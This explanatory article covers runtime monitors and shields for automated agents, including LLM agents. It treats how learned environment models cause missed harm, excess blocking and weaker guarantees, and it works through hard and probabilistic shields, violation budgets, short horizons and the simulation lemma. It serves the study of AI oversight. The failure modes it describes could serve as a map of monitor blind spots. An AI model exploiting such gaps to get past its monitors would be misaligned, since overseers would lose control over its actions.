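# How much safety a runtime monitor loses when it relies on a learned environment model

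## What does a runtime monitor need an environment model for?

A runtime monitor checks the actions an automated agent proposes during operation and can block or replace them. The agent may be an autopilot, a robot, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) or a large language model that operates software. Engineers add a monitor when they cannot verify the agent itself. The main advantage, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that verifying the monitor does not get harder as the agent grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the work when the agent changes.

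Computer scientists call a runtime monitor a shield when they compute it from a finite set of states and a formal safety requirement. Control engineers, who work with continuous quantities such as speed and thrust, use a safety filter, which changes a proposed input only as much as safety requires. Both have to check an action before its consequences occur, so both need a model of how the environment responds. Sometimes the designer has the true model. More often the model is estimated from data, and errors in the estimate affect which actions the monitor classifies as safe.

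### Why checking the present is not enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield must slow the car long before it reaches the edge, before anything abnormal has happened.

Hobbs and colleagues work out a similar case exactly. An object approaches a wall and can brake with at most one unit of acceleration. At distance $d$, the highest speed from which it can still stop is $\sqrt{2d}$. Above that speed, no available action can prevent a collision, even though the object has not hit anything yet. This limit depends on the model of the brakes. If the real brakes had half the assumed strength, the true limit would be $\sqrt{d}$, and a monitor using the assumed strength would accept speeds up to about 40% above it.

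Slower hazards have the same structure. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household agent that puts water on the stove and is then asked to fetch a package from the porch. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that fires in the tenth minute fires too late if the agent needs three minutes to walk back.

### One decision near a ledge

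Suppose a wheeled robot drives on a warehouse platform with an unguarded edge. The floor is divided into lanes parallel to the edge, with lane 1 right beside it. At each step, the robot can drive on in its lane or move one lane away from the edge. Because the floor is greasy, the robot slides one lane toward the edge with probability 0.1, whichever move it attempts. Otherwise, the move works as intended.

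This description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the lanes, plus "fallen"), a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. The safety requirement is that the robot never falls. The violation probability is the probability that the robot breaks this requirement, either within some number of future steps, called the horizon, or at any time in the future. The risk threshold is the highest violation probability the monitor is set to allow. In this example, the horizon is three steps and the threshold is 0.01.

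Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual calculation as

$$\text{risk}_H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{H-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $V_{H-1}(s')$ is the smallest violation probability achievable from $s'$ over the remaining steps. The formula therefore assumes that the robot behaves as safely as it can after the action in question.

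Suppose the robot is in lane 2 and the agent proposes to drive on. With probability 0.1 it slides into lane 1, where even the safest behavior leaves a 0.1 chance of falling in the two remaining steps. With probability 0.9 it stays in lane 2, where it can fall only by sliding twice in a row, which has probability 0.01. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, which exceeds the threshold, so the monitor rejects the action. Moving away has a risk of exactly 0.01, so the monitor allows it.

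| Lane | Risk of driving on | Risk of moving away | Outcome at threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.109 | Neither action meets the threshold |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.01 | Only moving away passes |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Both pass |

In lane 1, the monitor has no acceptable action. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and their shield then falls back on the least unsafe action, which here is moving away at a risk of 0.109. They ran a similar experiment in a grid world with a slip probability of 0.1, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and lava in place of the drop. The shields enforced a minimum distance from the lava, and the learning agent fell in only a few times. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

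The designer chooses the horizon and the threshold, and both choices affect what the monitor forbids. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), suggests using the mission time, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes as the horizon. Over an unlimited horizon, an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen, so a limit on its probability would forbid nearly everything. The review shows the effect of the threshold with a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course 5% of the time, over a horizon of 20 steps. At thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone still learned to fly between two buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. At a threshold of zero, it flew around the buildings and ended with a lower reward.

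### Warning, blocking and correcting

A prediction of danger can trigger an alarm or an intervention. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then took over, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

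An agent that receives a warning can also use it poorly. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents predictions of what their proposed actions would lead to and let them decide whether to change course. On a benchmark of digital workflows, the score for keeping to safety rules fell by 3.41 points for Qwen3.5-27B and rose by 2.61 for GPT-5.6-Terra. When the agents consulted the predictions, they changed their action about nine times in ten, but most of these changes did not improve safety. When the same kind of prediction was used by a gate that could refuse an action, all four models tested scored higher on safety than they did without predictions.

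A monitor that intervenes can do so before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the monitor gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the monitor replaces the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. Both versions aim for minimum interference, meaning that the monitor forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.

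The practical differences matter mostly during learning. Preemptive shielding leaves the final choice with the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Correcting the agent's action after it chooses works with almost any agent, including one that is already trained and has no information about the shield. Könighofer and colleagues warn that careless correction can slow exploration and lead the learner to credit the wrong action for the reward.

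When a monitor rejects an action, a controller called the backup policy takes over. It might brake, land or, in the F-16's case, roll level and pull up. The handover can be gradual. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) fitted a modified F-16 with a safety filter that blends the pilot's command with a backup maneuver, ranging from no intervention to a full override. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits in all fourteen test scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break them. It uses its model of the aircraft to simulate the backup maneuver forward from the current state, and intervenes as the aircraft nears the point where that maneuver would no longer bring it back safely. The model therefore has to predict the backup maneuver accurately, as well as the danger.

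### Exact and learned models

An exact model is one whose safety-relevant transitions equal those of the real environment. Because only those transitions have to match, a model of the delivery drone can omit the temperature and the destination, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, and still be exact about collisions.

Exact models come from environments whose rules are written down. A board game's rulebook specifies what every move does, and a simulator's source code specifies how the simulated world behaves. Pranger and Könighofer's software, for example, generates the shield's model automatically from the definition of the grid world, so the model matches the grid world by construction. Such a model is exact for the simulator, but it may not be exact for a real warehouse floor.

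Physical knowledge of an environment tends to give bounds rather than exact probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second when the valve is open. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add six liters before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 liters. The shield doesn't require the probability of any particular flow, as long as the real flow stays within the bounds.

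For most agents, nobody has written a model of the environment. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that the dynamics are usually assumed to be known but seldom are in practice. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing model the typical case in reinforcement learning. The remedy is to learn a model by estimating its transition probabilities from observed data, most simply by counting. Wang and colleagues recorded 184 transitions from the state in which the household agent is in the kitchen with the stove off. The stove came on next in 31 of them, so their model gives that transition a probability of 16.85%, though another batch of recordings would have given a somewhat different number.

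A designer can also try to build a shield without a full model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) reports that such shields typically look only one or a few steps ahead. The paper's own method looks further ahead by learning to estimate the probability that a whole multi-step maneuver will end safely. Like a learned environment model, this estimate can be wrong.

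A shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", as Könighofer and colleagues put it, wherever that model comes from. A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a camera recognizes the obstacle. This dependence is especially clear in the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, which computes the shield by solving a game between the system and its environment. The system wins any play in which the environment does something the model rules out, so the proof of safety covers only environments that conform to the model.

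### Three kinds of loss

In the ledge example, suppose the monitor uses a learned slide probability of 0.05 when the true value is 0.1. It then computes the risk of driving on in lane 2 as about 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the monitor allows the action, although the true risk is 0.019. The loss in this case is more harm, because the requirement is broken more often than the designer meant to allow.

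With the threshold at 0.02, the true risk of driving on in lane 2 is acceptable. But a cautious designer with little data uses the highest slide probability that seems consistent with it, say 0.14. The computed risk is then about 0.036, so the monitor blocks the action. Blocking acceptably safe actions is conservatism, and it leaves work undone. Brorholt and colleagues describe the same choice with an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A shield that uses the top of that range blocks the action, one that uses the bottom allows it, and only more data can show which is right.

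The remaining loss is a weaker guarantee. A designer with an exact model can state a bound on risk outright, but with a learned model the careful value of 0.14 is itself estimated from data, and an unlucky sample could have put it below the true value. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore claim safety "with high confidence", which means that the bound holds unless the data were misleading, and that this has a small stated probability.

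A single score combining harm and conservatism would not suit every application, because their relative importance varies. Hobbs and colleagues compare elevator doors with fighter jets. A door that reopens for no reason is a minor nuisance compared with one that misses a person, so its designers should tolerate false alarms. In a jet, however, too much conservatism can itself cause harm. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection altogether.

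Experiments show why the quantities should be reported separately. The monitor built by Wang and colleagues cut unsafe behavior by 65.37% when it responded to danger by prompting the agent to reconsider, and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. A stricter setting that halted the agent cut unsafe behavior by 93.60% but reduced task completion further. Which setting is better depends on how much harm an unfinished task does. In the workflow tests by Zhao and colleagues, the blocking gate raised GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score from 64.41 to 74.50 and lowered its task completion from 85.69 to 77.26. Averaged over the models, it also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes).

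Such figures do not show whether a monitor's guarantee is justified. Suppose two designers each build a monitor for the ledge, and both use a slide probability of 0.1. The first took the number from a complete and correct specification of the floor, while the second saw the robot slide twice in twenty moves. The two monitors pass and block the same actions, so the robot falls equally often and gets the same amount of work done under either. Only the first designer can justify the bound on risk, because the second could easily have seen one slide or four in twenty moves.

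## What is guaranteed when the model is exact?

The baseline for measuring any loss caused by a learned model is what a shield achieves with an exact one. If harm must never happen, an exact model yields a shield that is completely safe and no stricter than necessary. If a small probability of harm is acceptable, the usual shields can let an agent take several times the permitted risk, even with an exact model.

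### Ruling out harm entirely

A hard shield allows no risk at all. Könighofer and colleagues describe its construction as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment then picks any outcome that the model lists as possible, however unlikely. The calculation works backward from harm:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome that already carries a mark.
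3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The unmarked states form the winning region. In each one, the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie inside the region, and the shield allows exactly those actions. The computing time grows linearly with the size of the model.

Suppose now that only lanes 1 and 2 of the warehouse are greasy and that the robot can also steer toward the edge. The first round marks lane 1, because the robot may slide off the edge whichever move it attempts. The second round marks lane 2, because the robot may slide into lane 1. Lane 3 is dry, so the robot can stay there, and the marking stops. The shield lets the robot use lane 3 but blocks it from steering into lane 2.

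A slide probability of 0.001 or 0.5 would have produced the same shield as 0.1, because the construction uses only the transition graph, which records which next states are possible. A learned model with badly wrong probabilities therefore still gives the right hard shield if its graph is right.

A missing transition, however, can make the shield unsafe. Suppose the learned model omits the slide in lane 2 because nobody ever recorded one. Lane 2 then stays unmarked, and the shield lets the robot drive there indefinitely. Eventually the robot slides into lane 1, and from there it may slide off the edge.

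*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves how far the model's graph may differ from the real system's. If the requirement is only to avoid bad states, the graph must include every transition the real system has. It may also include transitions the real system lacks, in which case the shield remains safe but may block more than it needs to. If the agent must also reach a goal eventually, the two graphs have to match exactly, since an imaginary transition could make a dead end look like a route to the goal. These results hold even when the agent cannot fully observe its state. The shield then tracks the set of states the agent might be in, which also requires only the graph.

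If the graph is correct, a hard shield blocks only the actions it must. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the model in which the action would have a nonzero probability of causing harm, whatever the agent did afterwards. In some environments, however, the shield must block every action. On the original warehouse floor, where every lane is greasy, the marking spreads from lane to lane until it covers the whole platform.

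### Putting a number on the risk

A probabilistic shield replaces the marks with probabilities. Let $V_k(s)$ be the smallest violation probability achievable from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for every other state. An unsafe state keeps the value 1, and for the others each round of the calculation uses the round before:

$$V_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

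This procedure is value iteration. On the original floor, it gives the following values.

| Steps left | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.0118 | 0.001 |
| Unlimited | 0.1111 | 0.0123 | 0.0014 |

For example, the robot's best move in lane 2 with four steps left is to move away from the edge. With probability 0.1 it slides into lane 1, where the three-step value is 0.109, and with probability 0.9 it reaches lane 3, where the value is 0.001. The four-step value in lane 2 is therefore 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0118. The shield then compares each action's risk with the threshold, as before.

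The last row assumes that the floor extends without limit away from the edge, so the robot can escape for good. (With a wall on the far side, it would eventually slide all the way back, and the unlimited risk would be 1 in every lane.) The risks in the other rows rise toward those in the last row as the number of rounds increases, so a designer who wants the unlimited risk but stops the calculation early gets a number that is too low. With a threshold of 0.012, a monitor that stops calculating after four rounds would approve moving away in lane 2, although the true risk is 0.0123.

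*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) warns about this error and uses an algorithm that also computes an upper bound. The software by Pranger and Könighofer uses sound algorithms of this kind by default. The error comes from the arithmetic, so it can occur even with a perfect model.

Some shields have no fixed threshold. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action. At $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. In lane 1 with three steps left, this rule would let the robot drive on at a risk of 0.19, because the safest alternative has a risk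 of 0.109. If a risk-free action is available, the rule blocks every action with any risk.

### Small risks that add up

These shields check one action at a time, on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing makes it do so.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-step model. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that has a 0.1 probability of causing a crash. The total crash probability over the four steps must not exceed 0.1, so a single risky action reaches the limit. But if the agent takes one and doesn't crash, the shield calculates the risk of a second as 0.1 again, because the agent could still act safely from then on. The shield therefore allows the second risky action, and then the third and fourth. An agent that takes the risky action at every step has a crash probability of $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$.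 Over twenty such steps, the probability would be 0.88.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a series of bad choices could break the requirement with high probability. Könighofer and colleagues still prefer this design, since the alternative they consider is hard to compute and blocks actions because of earlier risks that turned out well.

The excess can be very large. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested several shields that had a complete and correct model, combining them with agents that pursued reward without regard for safety. One shield limited only the extra risk of each action. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, it allowed every action the agent proposed, and the violation probability was 0.479, the same as with no shield.

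### Carrying a violation budget

The remedy is to keep an account. In the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent starts with a violation budget equal to the total probability of harm it may cause. Whenever it chooses an action, it also assigns a budget $b(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to two rules:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') \le b(s), \qquad b(s') \ge V(s').$$

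The first rule keeps the expected next budget at or below the current one. The second requires the budget at each state to be at least the smallest violation probability achievable from that state, or a safe upper bound on it. An unsafe state therefore needs a budget of 1.

In the four-step example with a limit of 0.1, a shortcut requires $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times b \le 0.1$, so $b$ must be zero and the agent has to act safely from then on. With a limit of 0.2, the agent would have 0.111 left after one shortcut and 0.012 after two, which is too little for a third. The total risk from the two shortcuts would be 0.19.

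The proof of safety uses the same two rules. The expected budget never rises, and every run that has ended in harm has a budget of 1. The probability of harm by any given time therefore cannot exceed the expected budget at that time, which cannot exceed the starting budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the values $V$ are exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit.

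They tested the method in simulated tasks with known safety dynamics, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. They generally learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly when they had to find a safe route around lava. Shielded agents also have more to learn, since they have to choose budgets as well as actions.

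A finished agent cannot supply a shield with budgets, and Heck and colleagues prove that without them a shield cannot both keep every agent within the safety limit and leave alone every agent that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor. In either one, it can pass safely or take an action that is certain to cause harm, and the overall probability of harm may be at most 0.5. An agent that causes harm in only one corridor, whether left or right, is within the limit, but an agent that causes harm in both exceeds it.

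When the robot is in the left corridor and the agent proposes the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the action, it must block the harmful action on the right, which interferes with the agent that causes harm only there. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the agent that causes harm only on the left. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with any acceptable agent. At a threshold of zero, the hard shield does both.

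This is consistent with the result about budgets. An agent with a budget has to divide it before the coin lands, for instance 1 for the left corridor and 0 for the right, and that division supplies the information that an ordinary shield lacks.

For agents that provide no such information, Heck and colleagues build shields that aim to be as permissive as safety allows. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices and allow each one if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The results for a simulated delivery drone with a limit of 0.2 show the drawbacks of each approach.

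| Shield | Violation probability | Share of proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard shield | 0 | 20.7% |
| Limit on each separate action | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from logs, with memory of the run | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 0.054 | 23.9% |

The shield with memory used the whole allowance and let through about three times as many actions as the hard shield. Even with a perfect model, it still blocked about a third of actions.

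Heck and colleagues' method can also extend such a shield during deployment, but only between runs. In the coin-toss example, a run could add permission for harm on whichever side it goes, left or right. Either resulting shield is safe by itself, but if the update took effect during the run, the agent could cause harm whichever way the coin fell.

### Danger beyond the horizon

Value iteration starts by assigning a risk of zero to every state that is not already unsafe. A shield with a ten-step horizon therefore does not account for any risk after the tenth step.

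Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a hill road, which is safe, or a valley road, which is 100 steps long and has no exits or room to turn around. Water is rising in the valley. The probability that the water sweeps the vehicle away is 1 in 10,000 at the first step, 2 in 10,000 at the second, and so on up to 100 in 10,000 at the last. The monitor's model has these exact probabilities, and the monitor uses a horizon of ten steps and a threshold of 0.01.

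At the junction, the ten-step risk of the valley road is about 0.0055, so the monitor allows the vehicle to take it. The risk over the whole road is about 0.40. After five steps, the ten-step risk rises above 0.01 and the monitor rejects driving on, but by then the vehicle has no better option. With a 100-step horizon, the monitor would have kept the vehicle out of the valley. In general, the horizon has to extend from the last chance to escape the harm to the time it would occur.

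Adding exits to the road would not be enough. If the vehicle could leave after any step, the risk of going one step further and then leaving would never exceed 0.01, so a shield that doesn't track past risk would allow the whole road, again at a total risk of about 0.40. A longer horizon would not change this, but a violation budget would stop the vehicle in time.

In Atari games, a shield that looks only a few steps ahead can prevent some safety violations but misses others, even with an exact model. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used the game emulator itself as the model, so the model had no learning error. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix every violated safety property they had judged simple. One of these was overheating the gun in Assault, which the player can always avoid by not firing. In Bowling, however, a ball that misses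 every pin does so hundreds of frames after the throw, so a shield with such a short lookahead cannot detect the miss in time to block the throw.

Looking further ahead takes more computation. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the computation needed to search the emulator as substantial, even at a horizon of five steps. With a learned model, a longer horizon also lets errors accumulate over more steps, which is one reason Jansen and colleagues chose a finite horizon.

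### Which failures come from learning?

Comparing a learned shield only with its risk threshold means counting all of these failures as model error. The proper comparison is with the same shield using an exact model, at the same horizon and threshold. Blocked actions need the same comparison, since even the best of the drone shields above blocked a third of the actions the agent proposed.

Suppose that in the four-step example a learned model puts the crash probability of a shortcut at 0.05 when the true value is 0.1, and the agent takes every shortcut the shield allows. For agents that do not choose at random between actions, the true crash probabilities are as follows.

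| Shield, with a limit of 0.1 | Exact model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each action separately | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Carries a violation budget | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The shield that judges each action separately allows all four shortcuts under either model, so none of its excess risk comes from learning. With the learned model, the shield with a budget subtracts too little from its budget for the first shortcut and therefore allows a second. The resulting 0.09 increase in risk is entirely due to the learned model's error.

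## How does a small error in the model become a large error in predicted risk?

A small error in a model's predictions for each step can become a large error in predicted risk over many steps, because the chance of harm accumulates. Suppose a robot patrols a narrow walkway and has a 0.001 probability of falling off at each step, whatever it does. The probability that it falls within 100 steps is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. If its monitor uses a learned model in which the robot never falls, the model predicts 99.9% of steps correctly, but its predicted risk over 100 steps is zero.

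The simulation lemma limits how far such errors can grow. If the model's one-step error is at most $e$, its predicted probability of a violation within $H$ steps is off by at most $H \times e$. On the walkway, $e$ is 0.001 and $H$ is 100, so the limit is 10 percentage points, and the actual error is close to that.

### Measuring the error of one step

The one-step error is the total variation distance between the real and the learned next-state distributions, taken at the state and action where it is largest:

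$$e = \max_{s,a}\ \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} \left| P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) \right|.$$

Here $P$ stands for the real probabilities and $\hat{P}$ for the learned ones. The distance is the largest possible difference between the two probabilities of the same event. On the walkway, the real robot stays on with probability 0.999 and falls with probability 0.001, while in the model these probabilities are 1 and 0. The two differences add up to 0.002, and the distance is half of that, 0.001.

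Papers differ on whether the distance includes the factor of one half. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) leaves it out, so its error for the walkway would be 0.002, and divides by two later. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), which presents a shielding method for unknown environments, writes the distance with the usual symbol for the full sum, but a footnote defines it with the half included. Combining formulas from the two papers without checking can give a limit half as large as it should be.

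### Why the error grows at most in proportion to the horizon

The proof compares a run of the real system with a run of the model.

1. Two distributions at distance $e$ overlap in all but $e$ of their probability. One can therefore draw a next state from each in such a way that the two draws agree with probability at least $1-e$.
2. Start the real system and the model in the same state, and use the same policy (the rule that chooses the actions) in both. After one step, the two runs are in the same state with probability at least $1-e$.
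3. As long as the runs agree, the same argument applies to the next step. They therefore stay identical for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$.
4. Identical runs either both break the safety requirement or both keep it. The two violation probabilities can differ only because of runs that separate, so they differ by at most $1-(1-e)^H$, which is never more than $He$.

Lobel and Parr use this overlap argument to bound errors in expected reward. They show that their bound cannot be improved with a two-state example in which one version of the system stays in a state forever and the other leaves it with a fixed small probability at each step. The walkway has the same structure, and its error is exactly $1-(1-e)^H$, so no smaller bound that uses only $e$ and $H$ can hold in general.

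The proof assumes the same policy in the model and in reality, but a monitor calculates the risk of the safest policy, which may differ between the two. The calculated risk is still off by at most $He$, because no policy's risk is off by more than that. But if the backup policy follows what is safest in the model, its real risk can exceed the smallest achievable risk by up to $2He$, because the model may understate that policy's risk by up to $He$ and also overstate the risk of the truly safest policy by up to $He$. Lobel and Parr derive the same doubling for reward.

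The lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), who needed to know in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* how accurate an agent's model must be before the agent can plan with it. Their version is much coarser. It measures the error of each transition probability separately, and the error it permits shrinks with the square of the product of the horizon and the number of states. With 100 states, 100 steps, a total payoff of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, each probability has to be accurate to about $10^{-12}$, up to a constant factor. In the newer version, an accuracy of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ is enough.

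Kearns and Singh begin their proof by setting aside every run that uses a very unlikely transition, because such runs contribute little to the expected payoff. In a safety problem, all of the harm may occur in those runs. An error tolerance that is reasonable for payoff can therefore be useless for safety if it is larger than the risk threshold.

Errors in predicted reward also grow faster with the horizon than errors in the predicted probability of a violation. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the usual form of the lemma, in which the reward error grows with the square of the effective horizon. An agent can earn reward at every step, so an early error in a predicted run also affects all the later rewards, whereas a violation counts only once.

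### Turning the limit into a safety margin

A designer who knows $e$ can subtract a margin of $He$ from the risk threshold and allow only actions whose predicted risk is below the result. Goodall and Belardinelli build the learned-model version of RECREG on this rule. On the walkway, the margin is 0.1, which exceeds a threshold of 5%, so the monitor would have to block every action, even those with a predicted risk of zero. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require a one-step error of 0.0001. Shortening the horizon to ten steps would also reduce the margin to 0.01, but a monitor with so short a horizon can miss dangers such as the flooded valley road.

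The proofs in *RECREG* and the earlier *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* both conclude that the model contributes at most half of $He$ to the error. The walkway is a counterexample, since half of $He$ is 5% and the true error is 9.5%. Both proofs replace the risk over a whole run with an average over its steps, and in that average a robot that falls at step 90 counts as fallen for only about a tenth of the run. The margin in *RECREG* is still large enough if the monitor calculates the model's risk exactly, but it needs to be 1.5 times as large if the monitor estimates that risk from simulated runs.

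### Transitions missing from the data

Suppose a robot has a 0.001 probability of falling at each step, and someone puts it back after each fall. The designer records 1,000 steps and estimates the fall probability by dividing the number of falls by 1,000. Even with careful record-keeping, the probability of seeing no falls is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and the resulting model would then predict that the robot never falls.

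| Falls in 1,000 steps | Chance of this result | Estimated fall probability | Predicted 100-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.001 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.002 | 18% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.003 or more | 26% or more |

With a risk threshold of 5%, the monitor should block the patrol, but in 37% of cases it would allow it. With a threshold of 10%, the patrol is acceptable, and the monitor would block it in 26% of cases. The same amount of data can thus lead to more harm or to more conservatism, depending on luck and on the threshold. (A confidence interval would at least warn the designer that 1,000 steps without a fall are compatible with a fall probability of 0.001.)

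A wrong probability usually does less damage than a missing transition. If the model put the fall probability at 0.0008, it would predict a 100-step risk of 7.7%, which is too low but the right order of magnitude. The general reason is in Kearns and Singh's proof: if every learned probability is within 1% of its true value, the probability of any particular 100-step run is off by a factor of at most $1.01^{100}$, about 2.7, in either direction. The model would then predict a true risk of 0.001 as between about 0.0004 and 0.0027. No such limit applies when the model gives a possible transition a probability of zero, because the calculation then leaves out every run that uses it.

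Total variation distance does not reflect this difference. It gives the same error, 0.001, for estimating a slide probability of 0.1 as 0.101 and for estimating a fall probability of 0.001 as zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, by contrast, is infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) restates the lemma using this divergence, partly because it suits continuous systems. For a tolerance of 0.01 over 100 steps, the condition requires the divergence to stay below $5 \times 10^{-9}$ in every state, so a model with a missing transition automatically fails. But a designer cannot calculate the true divergence without the real probabilities, or detect a missing fall from a test log that contains no falls.

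A modeler could try to avoid missing transitions by giving every conceivable transition a small probability. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that, in problems where an agent tries to reach a target, this makes every state reachable from every other, so every policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1. If the target is an unsafe state and the horizon is unlimited, the monitor calculates a risk of 1 for every action and blocks them all.

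### From no risk to certain harm

Over an unlimited horizon, an arbitrarily small model error can change the violation probability from 0 to 1. A robot that patrols forever with a fixed chance of falling at each step, even one in a billion, is certain to fall eventually, but a model that omits the fall predicts zero risk. The simulation lemma gives no useful bound here, because $He$ eventually exceeds 1 and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

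The jump matters in practice only if the system runs for long enough. If the probability of a fall is one in a billion per step, the first fall comes after a billion steps on average. The jump also depends on the run having no safe end. Suppose that at each step the robot has a 0.01 chance of finishing its patrol, after which it can no longer fall. A small error in the model then causes only a small error in the eventual risk. With a fall probability of 0.001 per step, the probability that the robot ever falls is $0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01)$, or 9.1%. With a fall probability of one in a billion per step, it is about one in ten million.

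Lobel and Parr point out that discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, has the same effect as ending the run at a random time. The standard lemma for discounted reward can therefore give a finite limit over an infinite run, but that limit does not apply to an undiscounted requirement such as "never fall".

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, study a similar jump in a standard measure of how differently two states of a Markov chain behave. (A Markov chain is an MDP with no actions left to choose.) A slight change in the transition probabilities can change the measure abruptly, which undermines its use on models estimated from data. They show exactly when this can happen and give an efficient algorithm to check for it.

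In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli handle unlimited horizons by assuming a finite number of steps within which every unacceptable action already exceeds the risk threshold. For instance, a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance hits the obstacle within a bounded time. On the walkway with a threshold of 5%, the assumption holds with 52 steps. If the fall probability were one in a billion, it would take about 51 million steps. The horizon the designer needs therefore depends on the fall probability, which the model may have wrong.

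### How a monitor selects for its own mistakes

A monitor passes actions whose predicted risk is low. Some of these actions are safe, and others have a predicted risk that is too low by chance. The more actions the monitor judges, the more of these underestimated risks it lets through.

Suppose an agent can choose from 20 actions, each of which causes harm 10% of the time, and the designer has tried each one 20 times. The probability that a given action caused no harm in its trials is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The probability that at least one of the 20 looks perfectly safe is $1 - (1 - 0.9^{20})^{20}$, or about 92.5%.

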